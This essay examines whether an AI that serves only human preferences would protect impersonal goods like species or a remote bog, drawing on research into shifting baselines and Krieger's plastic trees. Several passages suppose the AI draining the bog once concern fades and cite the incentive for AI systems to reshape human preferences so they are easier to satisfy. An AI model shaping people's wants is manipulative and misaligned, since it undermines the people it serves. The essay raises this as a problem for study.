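# Shifting baselines, manufactured indifference and the protection of impersonal goods

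## What is an impersonal good, and how would an AI that serves preferences protect one?

An impersonal good is something that people consider valuable apart from any benefit to a person or other sentient being. A species is the usual example. Someone who thinks it would be bad for a rare moss to die out, even if it has no use and nobody would notice its absence, regards the moss as an impersonal good. People think the same way about wild places that no one visits. Some also think this way about a dying language, or a style of singing whose last masters have no pupils. They believe its end would be a loss beyond whatever the remaining singers and their listeners lose. Animal welfare falls outside the definition because an animal such as a rattlesnake can fare well or badly, so what is good for it benefits a sentient being. A species or a bog has no experiences, so protecting it for its own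 sake does not benefit a sentient being in this way.

Philosophers dispute whether any impersonal goods exist. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys the arguments over whether the value a thing has as an end is always value *for* someone, or whether a thing can be good *simpliciter*, meaning good without benefiting anybody. Many of these arguments try to show that one of the two ideas is incoherent or superfluous, and Abma judges that none has yet proved decisive. Christine Korsgaard, in *On Having a Good* (2014), defends the view that everything good is good for someone, but grants that some cases seem to count against it. A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones even if the two worlds have no inhabitants in common, so that there is nobody for whom the happy world is better. Much of the case for impersonal goods rests on intuitions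 like this. Livermore's *Valuing Diversity* (2024) observes that many people feel they have reasons not to cause an extinction beyond the loss of medicines and birdwatching. The thought experiment of a last man who destroys the living world around him has kept philosophers discussing that feeling for half a century.

### Welfare, preferences and machines

The main rival to belief in impersonal goods is welfarism, the view that only well-being matters in itself. Bramble's *Welfarism* defines it as the view that facts about how individuals fare fully determine which of two possible worlds is better. In its pure form, things can improve only if some being becomes better off. The view is appealing because health, pleasure and peace seem good chiefly for making lives go better, and many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. The philosopher Simon Keller, whom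 Bramble quotes, objects that anyone who rejects welfarism must sometimes recommend making people worse off for the sake of a value that does no one any good, which can look like a fetish.

Great art is one of the standard counterexamples to welfarism. Susan Wolf argues that there is so much of it that if any one novel or painting had never existed, its admirers would have spent the time on another just as good. No single work therefore leaves its audience better off on balance, yet each is valuable. Bramble answers that a particular work can benefit people in a way that no other does, so without Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* many people would be worse off in one respect, and a welfarist needs only that to explain the painting's value. This is a fair answer for paintings that people visit, but it doesn't explain the value of a bog that nobody visits, and it applies to a dying art form only while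 the form still has an audience.

Welfarism leaves open what well-being is. On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Together, these views imply that the world improves only when people get what they want.

Much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, starts from a similar view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes that a machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", and that it should begin uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the wider family of such views "preferentist" and criticises it. On preferentist assumptions, an AI that serves one person should satisfy that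 person's preferences as fully as possible, and an AI that serves many should do the same for their preferences in aggregate.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers to estimate how common the approach is. Of these papers, 82% used preferences to stand in for values and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Both figures are probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. The review also found that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is less reliable because pairs of annotators agreed on the question only about half the time.

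A preference-serving AI here means an AI whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, however those are counted. This is an idealisation, since a working assistant also follows rules set by its developer, but it shows what preferences can do on their own. Such an AI gives no weight to the moss or the bog as such. It does give weight to people's wishes, which include wishes about things well beyond their own lives. A woman who will never go near the bog may still want it to be there. She has an existence preference, which is a wish that something should exist whether or not the person will ever use or see it. Her wish gives the AI a reason to keep the bog. The bog then has derivative protection, meaning that it is protected only because someone prefers that it be kept.

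### Existence value

Economists developed this way of valuing nature decades before anyone proposed building it into an AI. In *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Banzhaf (2016) traces it to a dispute among American conservationists. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the federal forestry service, wanted land put to the use that served the most people. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted wilderness left alone. For a long time economists sided with Pinchot, and people who loved wilderness assumed economics had nothing to offer them. The ecologist Aldo Leopold doubted that more than 5% of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use, and he complained that people who loved the rest kept inventing uses for them.

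In 1967 the economist John Krutilla argued, in effect, that ordinary economic accounts should include the loss to people who love a wild canyon when it is dammed, along with the price of electricity. He wrote that the preservation of a scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". Economists now use the term "existence value" for the value people place on a thing's existence, whether or not they use it.

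Researchers measure how much people value an impersonal good mostly by asking them. In *Understanding and valuing human connections to deep-sea methane seeps off Costa Rica*, Pereira, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 502 Costa Rican taxpayers about seeps 400 to 2,200 metres down, where gas escaping from the sea floor feeds colonies of mussels, tubeworms and crabs. Respondents chose repeatedly between leaving the seeps without explicit protection, at no cost, and paying about 70 cents to 15 dollars a year to protect them. They would pay the most for seeps with species found nowhere else, ahead of seeps that help the climate or shelter commercial fish. In *Valuing high-seas ecosystem conservation*, Xuan, Armstrong and colleagues found that people in Canada, Norway and Scotland would accept higher taxes to protect an oceanic bank some 600 kilometres east of Newfoundland, although few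 knew much about it.

So existence preferences do show up in surveys, even for places that almost no one will see. It is harder to tell how firmly people hold them. The Costa Rican respondents watched a two-minute film about the seeps before they chose, and the film may have created some of the preferences that the survey recorded. The Atlantic survey asked about fish stocks and litter as well as protected areas, so its figures mix existence value with use value.

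*Existence Value, Preference Satisfaction, and the Ethics of Species Extinction* (Stabell, 2019) discusses two objections, one of which is that satisfying a wish of this kind need not add to a person's well-being. People sometimes want things because they are misinformed or manipulated. Derek Parfit gave a clearer example, in which someone meets a stranger with a disease that everyone believes to be fatal, and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the well-wisher ever hearing of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery made the well-wisher's own life go better.

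Stabell accepts the example and restricts the theory to accommodate it. In his version, a satisfied preference counts towards well-being if the person knows it is satisfied and the preference is "high-grade". He suggests that a high-grade preference should be well-informed, compatible with widely accepted moral standards (which excludes sadistic wishes) and not adaptive, meaning not formed by adjusting to what is available.

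The other objection comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff. People who want a species to survive often want it for disinterested reasons, so he thinks economists are wrong to count the wish as a benefit to them. Stabell thinks this confuses what a person prefers with why she prefers it. She can want the species saved entirely for its own sake and still be better off for getting her wish, much as people find satisfaction in doing good to others. Existence value covers wishes on one's own behalf, wishes on behalf of other people, and wishes unrelated to human welfare, and Stabell concedes that only the self-regarding ones fit easily within welfarism.

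For that reason Stabell does not rely on existence value alone. His test case is a deep-sea mine that would supply copper for renewable energy but threaten a species of no known use. He suggests that public institutions may have one duty to promote human well-being, including satisfied preferences, and another to protect nature for its own sake, and that a stronger duty can override either. The case against the mine is stronger if the public cares more about the species, but the duty to nature counts regardless. A preference-serving AI has no such second duty, so its treatment of the species would depend on public feeling alone. Stabell's requirement of knowledge weakens that protection further, because scientists have yet to discover many of the animals on the deep-sea floor. People can want whatever lives there to survive, but they cannot know that this preference has been satisfied for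 a species no one has found.

### The bog

Suppose that a preference-serving AI acts for 1,000 people and has charge of a remote bog. None of them visits it, but 800 want it to exist, and each year of its existence counts as 10 units of satisfaction for each of those 800. The other 200 don't care. Draining the bog would satisfy other wishes, such as a wish for farmland, worth 5,000 units a year. Keeping it is worth 8,000 units a year, so the AI keeps it.

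Let *n* be the number of people who mind. Keeping the bog is worth 10*n* units a year, which equals the 5,000 from draining it when *n* is 500. If the AI leaves the bog alone in a tie, it keeps the bog until *n* falls below 500, which takes the loss of 301 of the original 800 people. If the bog has a value of its own, the comparison doesn't include that value at any point.

The example leaves out the public benefits of real bogs and the animals that live in them, so that the bog's protection depends only on existence preferences. *The economics of peatland restoration*, a study of Scotland, found that restoring damaged peatland would probably raise human welfare once its public benefits are counted. The example also assumes that one person's satisfaction can be added to another's, which Russell lists among the questions still open, and it considers the bog in isolation. Krutilla (1967), in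 a short article for the magazine *Resources*, wanted public agencies to weigh tastes by how many people have them and how strongly, as the AI does here. But he wanted them to do this across a whole system of landscapes, so that minorities would get their share. He warned that if agencies decide case by case, and each time favor the more common taste, the rare places will be lost one after another.

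Protection therefore ends while up to 499 people still mind. In the extreme case no one minds the loss, which means that from the moment of the loss onwards, no one who is alive or is born later prefers to any degree that the thing should exist. People who don't know about a loss can still mind it in this sense. If the AI drained the bog in secret, the 800 would feel nothing, but they would still want the bog to exist and their wish would have failed.

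A population can come to meet the condition in different ways. Its members may never have cared about the bog, because it lay beyond the mountains and nobody had heard of it. They may have cared once and stopped because someone persuaded them, because someone gave them something else to love, or because they got used to a poorer landscape, as research on "shifting baselines" suggests people do. Or those who cared may have died without changing their minds, and the people who replaced them never wanted the bog. Indifference is manufactured when someone's action or policy removed the wish to prevent the loss.

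On the day of the draining, the sum is the same in every one of these histories, with nothing on one side and 5,000 units on the other. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* makes the general point that if an AI aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, that standard does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its results by shaping what they want. Russell also considers it an unsolved practical problem to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

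The bog would lose its protection if 301 people stopped caring about it, or if they died and the people who replaced them felt nothing for it. Could an AI whose only aim is to satisfy preferences end the bog's protection in either of these ways? If no one was left to mind, would anything have gone wrong?

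## Do people stop caring about what they never knew?

In 1995 the marine biologist Daniel Pauly pointed out that fishers and marine scientists tended to take the fish stocks they met at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea, and measured every later decline from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks were smaller, and that generation took the smaller stocks as natural. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome, where a baseline is the state of the environment that a person takes as normal and measures change against. Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018) describes how a fish that was abundant for hundreds of years can dwindle while researchers go on judging it against the last few decades. People adjust to the loss of species without anyone having decided to give them up.

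The psychologist Peter Kahn came to a similar idea, which he calls environmental generational amnesia, through interviews with children. His *Children's Affiliations with Nature* (2002) draws on five such studies. Kahn (2026) explains in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* that people base their idea of a normal environment on what they experienced as children, so each new generation sees a more degraded world as normal. In *Environmental Amnesia*, he traces the idea to a 1995 study of 72 black children in inner-city Houston. Two-thirds of them knew about air and water pollution, and they spoke of it as a moral matter. One child objected to air pollution because it makes people sick and "that could be another person's life". These children did care about pollution, but Kahn worries about what children like them will compare their surroundings with. He also thinks the problem is hard to correct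 with historical records and information because it goes back to early childhood, as he writes in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*.

The imagined bog loses its protection once too few people want it. If people want only what they grew up with, support could fall that low without anyone persuading anybody. For this to happen, baselines would have to fall, and people with lower baselines would have to care less. Researchers have studied the fall in baselines far more than the loss of concern.

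### Four ways to be wrong about the past

In a hypothetical village, fifty pairs of swallows nested seventy years ago and five pairs nest now. A ten-year-old girl shows generational amnesia if she thinks five is the usual number because she has never seen more and nobody has told her otherwise. Her grandfather, who saw fifty pairs as a boy, shows personal amnesia if he adjusted his idea of normal as the birds declined and now believes there were always about five. His neighbour shows change blindness if he walked past the barns every day without noticing the decline. Another old man has a memory illusion if he remembers storks on the church roof, though no stork ever nested there.

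Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, count all four errors as parts of the syndrome. Jones's doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), treats only the two kinds of amnesia as its mechanisms. The narrower usage is more helpful for asking whether concern fades, because both kinds of amnesia shift the baseline itself.

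The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Suppose older villagers report a steep decline in birds and younger ones report hardly any. Generational amnesia would produce this pattern, but so would a memory illusion among the older villagers if bird numbers had never changed. To tell the two apart, researchers need an independent record of bird numbers. Jones had one for British garden birds, but many places have no such record.

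### How lowered baselines could cause further loss

Soga and Gaston's 2018 review gives three causes of shifting baseline syndrome. First, people lack data about the past. Most schemes for monitoring wildlife in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure was already more than half its present level. Second, people spend less time outdoors than earlier generations did, especially as children. Third, fewer people can name the plants and animals around them, which makes it harder to notice when one disappears.

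A lowered baseline can lead to further damage. People judge damage against their own baseline, so those used to a degraded place will see the next loss as slight. They tolerate it and feel less need to prevent another. They may also change their minds about what is worth protecting, and so make different choices about conservation. Officials may set targets that are too low and then feel satisfied when they meet them. Soga and Gaston give the example of the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where planners based conservation targets on present-day data alone, although fish had been declining for a very long time. In each case the environment gets poorer, and the next generation starts from a lower baseline.

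These feedback loops are plausible, but Soga and Gaston propose them as a framework. They support individual links with individual cases and describe several effects as likely or possible. They report no community in which anyone measured a whole loop, from a lowered baseline to further damage to a still lower baseline.

### How common are lowered baselines?

The widest evidence comes from Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*. They found 73 quantitative studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of perception, that compared how people of different ages, or with more and less experience of a place or trade, perceived the environment. Some researchers asked people what condition of the environment they thought was normal or healthy. Others asked how much it had changed, which is a less direct test.

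For each measure, Soga and Gaston recorded only the direction of the difference. If a study gave several results on the same matter, they counted the measure as unclear unless at least about 70% of the results agreed. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (85.9%, 95% confidence interval 75.0% to 93.4%). Including the 13 unclear measures in the total lowers the share to 71%.

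| Subject of the measure | Measures | Older people's baseline higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people's baseline higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, chiefly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

The pattern holds in poor and rich countries and on most continents. It is clearest for fisheries, where Pauly first described it. However, Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries researchers found no age difference and never published that result. The biodiversity row is the most relevant to a moss or a remote bog, and it contains five measures. More than half of the measures concern climate, and 60 of the 77 come from people such as farmers and fishers, who make a living from what they were judging. Their views of rainfall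 or catches may be a poor guide to how a city dweller thinks about a species she will never use.

Counting only the direction of each result also ignores its size, so a trivial difference between old and young counts as much as a large one. The differences vary widely between studies. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Some other studies found almost no difference.

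The studies were of moderate quality, with an average score of 2.0 out of 5. Only half of them examined even one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the result. All of them questioned people at a single point in time. Such a survey can't show whether a population's baselines are falling or are steady, with age groups differing for other reasons, such as how they grew up. Researchers would have to ask the same questions again over decades to find out, and Soga and Gaston found no study that had done so.

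People who kept written records of wet and dry years in China's Yellow River Basin seem to have called a year extreme when it was extreme by the standards of living memory. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared these records from 1470 to 1900 with a climate history reconstructed from tree rings. They sorted the years in both series into five levels, from severely dry to severely wet, and the two agreed only modestly. The match improved when they classified each year in the tree-ring series relative to a few decades instead of the whole period. The best span averaged 33 years, roughly one human generation. In a computer simulation, the same pattern appeared when the simulated people judged each year against their own experience, but not when they judged it against a shared archive.

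The improvement was small (about 5% for the full period and about 20% within two-century stretches), and it started from a weak correlation. Droughts also end, unlike extinctions, so the archives are better evidence that people reset their sense of normal within a generation than that they come to accept a permanent decline.

### Age, experience and what people hear from others

Gao and colleagues tested people's perceptions of nature in a place where it had declined and then partly recovered. Qunli New Town, in the Chinese city of Harbin, replaced a mostly rural settlement in the 2000s. Official records list 79 fish species in the Songhua River there in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and, after the water became cleaner and fish were restocked, 64 in 2020. Restoration projects also turned a degraded marsh into a wetland park and created another wetland, which endangered storks now use. The researchers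 interviewed 42 people and then analysed 1,018 online survey responses, comparing people's beliefs with the official record.

Most respondents were right about how green space, water quality and fish had changed. Age did not predict how much they knew. People knew more if they first came to the area earlier, were more interested in nature, stayed longer on each visit or had more education. This suggests that age in other surveys may partly reflect how long people have known a place. Young fishers have spent less time at sea than old ones, but in a new town where people of all ages have just arrived, older residents haven't known the area any longer than younger ones.

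People in Harbin made different kinds of mistakes. Some who had been there before the recovery remembered only improvement, which the researchers classify as personal amnesia. A 55-year-old electrician insisted that the site had always been empty, with no nature and no inhabitants. People who got their information from state-run television knew less about what the area used to be like. But a 69-year-old cleaner clearly remembered the old swamp, because her husband used to bring home wild duck eggs from it and she had pickled them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the official figures used to test people's accounts were limited, but they were the best available.

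In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between forest damage and lowered baselines in north-eastern Brazil. They interviewed adults in two villages, one beside a forest damaged by fire and logging and the other beside a forest that a sugar company guards. Older people could generally name more medicinal trees and shrubs. The researchers also asked whether ten native species had become more or less available since the person's childhood or first contact with them. If these plants had been becoming scarcer for decades, an eighty-year-old should report a greater loss than a twenty-year-old, but the answers did not differ by age in either village.

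Elders may have passed on what they knew, giving younger villagers an accurate picture of the past. Da Silva and colleagues favour this explanation, but they also mention that change may have been too gradual to divide the generations, and that the plants commonly grow in people's own orchards. Two villages are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the study does show that older and younger people can differ in what they know without differing in how much loss they perceive.

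In *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome* (2025), Haluza and Wagner also found a less regular pattern than the original theory predicts. Among 899 German speakers, younger people were generally less likely to recognise changes in biodiversity, but this did not hold across all age groups. Haluza and Wagner suggest that perceptions drift both up and down over time, although their survey, like the others, questioned people only once.

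### From a lowered baseline to indifference

Baselines often fall, or at least young people often hold lower ones. But a baseline is a belief about what is normal, and someone can be wrong about that and still care a great deal. Suppose thirty kinds of orchid once grew in a meadow and ten grow there now. A woman who thinks ten is the natural number may still fight to keep all ten. She may want the other twenty back once she learns about them. She may also want no more species to die out, including orchids she has never heard of.

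A lowered baseline can even make people protective of what they have. In north-central Arizona, a century without natural fires had made the pine forests much denser, and managers proposed thinning them and burning some of the undergrowth. Soga and Gaston's 2018 review reports that people living near the forests were less likely to agree to this, and that the researchers who surveyed them thought this was because residents were used to dense forest, so a thinned one did not look healthy to them. The residents still cared about the forest, although their idea of a normal one was historically wrong.

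Writers on shifting baseline syndrome are usually cautious about linking it to a loss of concern. In *Personalised ecology and the future of biodiversity*, Gaston, Phillips and Soga (2023) write that people "may" become more accepting of depleted nature because they do not understand how much it has changed. Soga and Gaston could not test this in their 2024 synthesis because they left out studies that had measured only support for environmental action, to avoid confusing what people perceive with what they favour. They say the next step is to find out how lowered baselines affect conservation efforts.

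Jones, Turvey and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). They asked 330 people about ten British bird species and compared the answers with long-term counts. Older participants' views of the past matched the counts better than younger participants' did. Older participants were also more likely to see a need for conservation action, but only for three declining species.

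This is evidence that lowered baselines reduce support for protection, but it does not show that people become indifferent. Someone who wrongly thinks a species is doing well will see no need to act, even if she would be very upset to lose it. If she learned the truth, she might be as worried as anyone, which is one reason proposed remedies include telling people about the past. She could also know about the decline without having lived through it. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports from the same study that the ability to recognise the birds by sight was even more closely associated than age with understanding how their numbers had changed. Participants said they had learned this from experience or from books.

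Among people who manage nature reserves, the effect seems weaker still. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, compared people with more and less experience of British reserves. For six bird species, they asked how many birds there were, the most there had been and how many the reserve should aim for. Jones's thesis reports no significant effect of experience. According to its calculations, a larger sample might have detected an effect, but one too small to matter much in practice. The effect of experience on the priority people gave a species varied between species. Managers are an unusual group, though, so we can't infer much about the public from these results.

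Some economists and ecologists have instead studied how much people would pay for conservation. Soga and Gaston cite a 2018 paper by McClenachan and colleagues titled *Shifted baselines reduce willingness to pay for conservation*. Willingness to pay is the usual measure of an existence preference, so this kind of result would matter more to a preference-serving AI than surveys about how many fish people think is normal. However, a person who would pay five dollars instead of ten to keep a bog still minds its loss.

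### The Dutch survey

A Dutch study seems to have found indifference itself. Venhof, Jeronimus and Martens (2025) surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 to 35 in early 2023 for *Environmental Distress Among Dutch Young Adults*. They reported significant "emotional indifference" towards nature and personal responsibility for it, and called this one of their most worrying observations. They suggested shifting baselines and a childhood with little contact with nature as possible explanations.

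The survey cannot test either explanation, because it included nobody over 35 for comparison and did not measure anyone's baseline. "Indifference" is also too strong a label for the answers. About 60% of respondents did not think that their way of living damaged their local environment, and Venhof and colleagues count this as evidence of indifference, but someone can hold that belief about cause and effect and still care very much about the place. Some 38% felt a duty to maintain the land for future generations, about 25% did not, and the rest were in between.

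Other answers from the same people suggest concern. About 36% were worried that they were losing things they valued about their area, and 34% were not. About 30% saw the disappearance of nature as a threat to health, which put it at the top of the list with heat. They averaged 24.6 on a scale of distress about changes to one's home environment, which runs from 9 to 45. An earlier Australian study found averages of 20.8 in an area that mining had hardly touched and 28.3 in one it had badly damaged. Venhof and colleagues warn that the settings differ, but a population that scored between those two did feel some distress.

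Many young Dutch people seem fairly detached from their surroundings. Nobody can tell whether that detachment is new, because there are no answers from their parents and grandparents at the same age.

### Concern for things people have never seen

People can care about animals that vanished long before they were born. In Scotland, some people are campaigning for the return of the lynx, although both lynx and wolves have been absent there for at least three hundred years, as Whitehead and Hare (2025) describe in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*. Three organisations are proposing to release lynx in the Highlands in stages over at least five years, and another project is studying a release in Northumberland, just across the English border. In January 2025 someone illegally released four lynx in the Cairngorms, and the animals were soon back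 in captivity. Nobody is actively proposing to bring back wolves, but Britain had its first wolf conference in 2024.

Whitehead and Hare think the loss of experience has shaped this debate but not ended it. With no memory of living beside lynx and wolves, people get their ideas of them from films, folklore and the news. Some imagine that the animals will restore the landscape, and overstate how well they would control deer. Others see them as a threat to livestock farming and rural life. Whitehead and Hare cite research from Spain in which people commonly took a pragmatic view of sharing the land with wolves in areas that had never lost them, while more polarised views dominated where wolves had disappeared. If that is right, absence can make opinions more extreme, which is close to the opposite of indifference. But the Scottish campaign is only partly evidence of concern for the animals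 themselves, because much of it rests on what they might do for forests and deer.

Lynx and wolves are also large and famous. So is the woolly mammoth, which died out nearly 4,000 years ago but is still familiar from children's books and films. Britain once had straight-tusked elephants and two species of rhinoceros too. Whitehead and Hare note that most of Britain's lost species have undergone "societal extinction", meaning that they have vanished from collective memory as well as from nature. Few people in Britain seem to miss its rhinoceroses. This is probably the best evidence that concern for a particular thing can disappear almost completely, and it suggests that people would be more likely to stop caring about a small moss that is absent from popular culture than about a wolf.

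Residents' feelings about fireflies in the Mexican city of Morelia offer a test over a shorter period. The city grew fifteenfold in area between 1960 and 2020, and fireflies disappeared from many of the places where they had lived. Rivera Ramírez, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss*, questioned 112 residents from three generations. Everyone over 50 had seen fireflies in the wild, but some of the younger people knew them only from films, stories or photographs. More than four-fifths of respondents had never heard a story about fireflies from anyone in their family or community. The researchers had expected the generations to value fireflies differently, because the city's growth could have given them different childhood experiences of nature.

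In one survey, about 86% of people said that fireflies were important to humans, mostly because they are beautiful or bring joy, and the answers did not differ significantly between generations. Generations did differ on how important fireflies were to ecosystems, but the young were not the least interested, and 11 of the 24 people who showed no particular interest were in the oldest group. Reduced contact with fireflies had not made young people noticeably less fond of them. However, the sample was small, and the researchers found some participants at science fairs and bookshops, where people may be keener on insects than average. Fireflies also survive in and around the city where the survey took place.

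Some people value things they have never known. The Costa Rican taxpayers who were willing to pay for deep-sea methane seeps had no childhood memories of them, so their willingness did not depend on any baseline. Their preference for seeps with unique species also suggests that rarity can make people value something more.

Growing scarcity can have the same effect when people notice it. During the nineteenth century, hunters reduced the American bison from tens of millions to about a thousand, and in 1905 campaigners founded the American Bison Society to save it. Hardly anyone had thought of saving bison when the plains were full of them. But this concern depends on knowing that there used to be more, and a lowered baseline takes that knowledge away. So scarcity could make people care more about an animal whose decline is well known, while an obscure animal declines without anyone caring.

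Concern may also have a source that does not depend on memory. The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested that humans have an inborn tendency to take an interest in other living things, an idea known as the biophilia hypothesis. If he was right, every generation starts with some of this interest, however poor its surroundings. But the interest would do little to protect a bog beyond the mountains, because it could attach itself just as easily to a garden, a dog or a plantation of pines.

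### How much concern fades

The evidence indicates that concern fades somewhat, but much less than the age differences in baselines might suggest. Jones and colleagues found younger people less likely to see a need for action, but only for three bird species in one country. The fireflies of Morelia and the lynx campaigns show that people can value what they have rarely or never seen. None of the surveys found a population in which nobody minded. Almost nobody minds the loss of ancient Britain's rhinoceroses, but people had thousands of years to forget them and no one kept their memory alive.

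Concern also seems more likely to fade after a loss than before it. While a bog exists, children who grow up knowing of it take it as part of the normal world, and the research on baselines gives no reason to think they will want it less than their parents did. They might grow bored with it, but boredom from familiarity is different from never having known better. In Harbin, for example, a 59-year-old factory worker said his interest in the new parks had been "sky-high" when they opened and that he no longer found them so enthralling.

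Once someone has drained a bog for farmland, people born later will see the farmland as normal, and few will think of asking for the bog back. Its loss would still go against the wishes of people who want every kind of wild place to survive, even if they never heard of this one. A specific attachment to this bog could well die with the people who had it. Where the damage comes in small steps, people can start to accept the loss while part of the bog is still there, since each step may become normal before the next.

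A preference-serving AI would drain the bog once 301 of the 800 people who want it, or about 38%, had stopped caring, so partial fading could be enough. No one has measured what share of people give up a wish to keep something because their baseline has dropped, so we can't say whether a real population would reach that point by itself, or how long it would take. If people in these studies changed at all, they did so without anyone setting out to alter their wishes. The planner Martin Krieger suggested in the 1970s that public policy could alter people's wishes deliberately.

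## Can people be taught to want a substitute?

Early in 1972 Los Angeles County installed plastic trees and shrubs down the middle of Jefferson Boulevard. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe explains in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974) that a new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median strip, too little for living trees. The plastic plants had factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes, and stood in epoxy-coated rock. *Time* magazine reported that the county installed 900 of them along 1.68 miles of road for $74,504. The county pointed out that they would not need watering or pruning and would not shed leaves.

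Within weeks someone had set fire to many of the plants and sawn up others. The county quickly replaced them, but *Time* reported that its supervisors had decided to grant no more contracts for plastic plants. Garden clubs feared for the city's reputation, and schoolchildren worried that birds would have nowhere to nest, as the *Los Angeles Times* recalled in *The Real Race Never Ends in L.A.* (1997). The county took the plants away in 1976. The actions of a few vandals are weak evidence of what most residents wanted, and nobody had tried to teach the residents to like plastic. Martin Krieger thought such teaching could work.

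### Krieger's case for plastic trees

Krieger's working paper *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?* came out in 1971, the year before the county planted anything, and the journal *Science* published an article of the same name in 1973. Krieger argued that any valley is unlike all others in some respect, so uniqueness can't be what makes a place precious. In his view, a valley becomes a rare environment, in the sense that matters to policy, when people learn to notice what sets it apart and to want it for that reason. He thought that advertising had done much of this teaching.

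It follows that people learn to want rare environments. Sagoff (1974), one of his sharpest critics, supplies evidence for this from American history. *On Preserving the Natural Environment* says that the early settlers of New England hated the forest. The poet Michael Wigglesworth called it "a waste and howling wilderness" in 1662, and in 1702 the minister Cotton Mather still contrasted the sorrows of the American wilderness with the earthly paradise of England. About a hundred years later, Americans were comparing the same kind of country to Eden.

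If people learned to want wilderness, Krieger reasoned, they could learn to want something else. Public policy could teach them to want environments "that are likely to be available at low cost". Advertising had created rare environments, and it could also "create plentiful substitutes". Builders had already made artificial prairies and wildernesses, and he saw no reason why people should find them unsatisfactory. He compared them to forged paintings, and thought it snobbish to insist on the original if a forgery gives us the same experience, except that we know it is a forgery.

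Krieger also discussed Niagara Falls, which would not keep the view people travel to see if it were left alone. Rock breaks away from the American Falls and piles up at the bottom, and in 1969 army engineers shut off the water for several months to study whether to remove the rock. The sight that visitors had learned to want was already partly the result of engineering, and either clearing the rock or leaving it would mean choosing how the falls should look.

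Krieger's own concern was social justice. Sagoff quotes his 1970 paper on pollution and the poor, in which he complained that under federal environmental policy "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". Rich people have the leisure to acquire a taste for beautiful scenery and the money to live near it. When a government protects an area, property prices rise and poorer residents have to leave. An artificial redwood grove at the end of a city bus route might give pleasure to far more people than a real one that few can afford to reach. This is a serious argument about how to spend public money on recreation, but it has less force for a remote bog that nobody visits, because a poor person can want the bog to exist just as much as a rich one.

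Even if people learned to value wilderness, policy may not be able to replace that taste. Americans acquired it over generations, without anyone planning it. A later series of posts from Resources for the Future, an American research institute for environmental economics, gives reasons to doubt that planners could do the same on purpose. Companies spend half a trillion dollars a year on marketing, but an old retailer's joke is that half the money is wasted and nobody knows which half. Some tastes may also be inborn. In several studies, people from different cultures tended to prefer open landscapes with visible water and patches of forest. That preference would do little to protect wild places, though, since a golf course also has open ground, water and trees.

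### Turning duties into preferences

Tribe thought Krieger was only being unusually frank about a common attitude. In Tribe's view, environmental law and policy analysis judged every decision by how well it satisfied individual wants. Anyone hoping to save a wilderness or a species therefore had to name a human want that its loss would frustrate, and this would become harder as technology provided other ways to satisfy the same wants. If people had received appropriate "education" and the most sophisticated analysis could then identify no want that real trees would serve better than plastic ones, Tribe writes, "the environmental inquiry would be at an end". Real trees cost more and die more easily, and they would add no satisfaction to make up for it.

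Tribe put the inverted commas around "education", and the argument depends on that word. Analysts who compare real trees with plastic ones by the wants people already have will usually find that people prefer real trees, but planners who may change those wants first can ensure that the comparison favours plastic.

Tribe did not think that formal analysis had to leave anything out. In his example, a study of the Delaware estuary, analysts put a dollar value on the swimming, fishing and boating that cleaner water would allow. Those figures could not include what clean water was worth to future generations or to the creatures in it. But someone who cared about these things could say how clean the water ought to be, and an analyst could then work out what people would have to give up to get it that clean. Economists call this shadow pricing. In the case of the imagined bog, a rule that the bog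 must stay means giving up the 5,000 units a year that farmland would have brought.

Officials can use a shadow price to see what it would cost to honour a value, but they still have to decide whether to honour it. Tribe was content to leave that decision to whoever was responsible for it. A preference-serving AI, however, could adopt a rule about the bog only if enough people preferred the rule, so the bog's protection would still derive from people's preferences.

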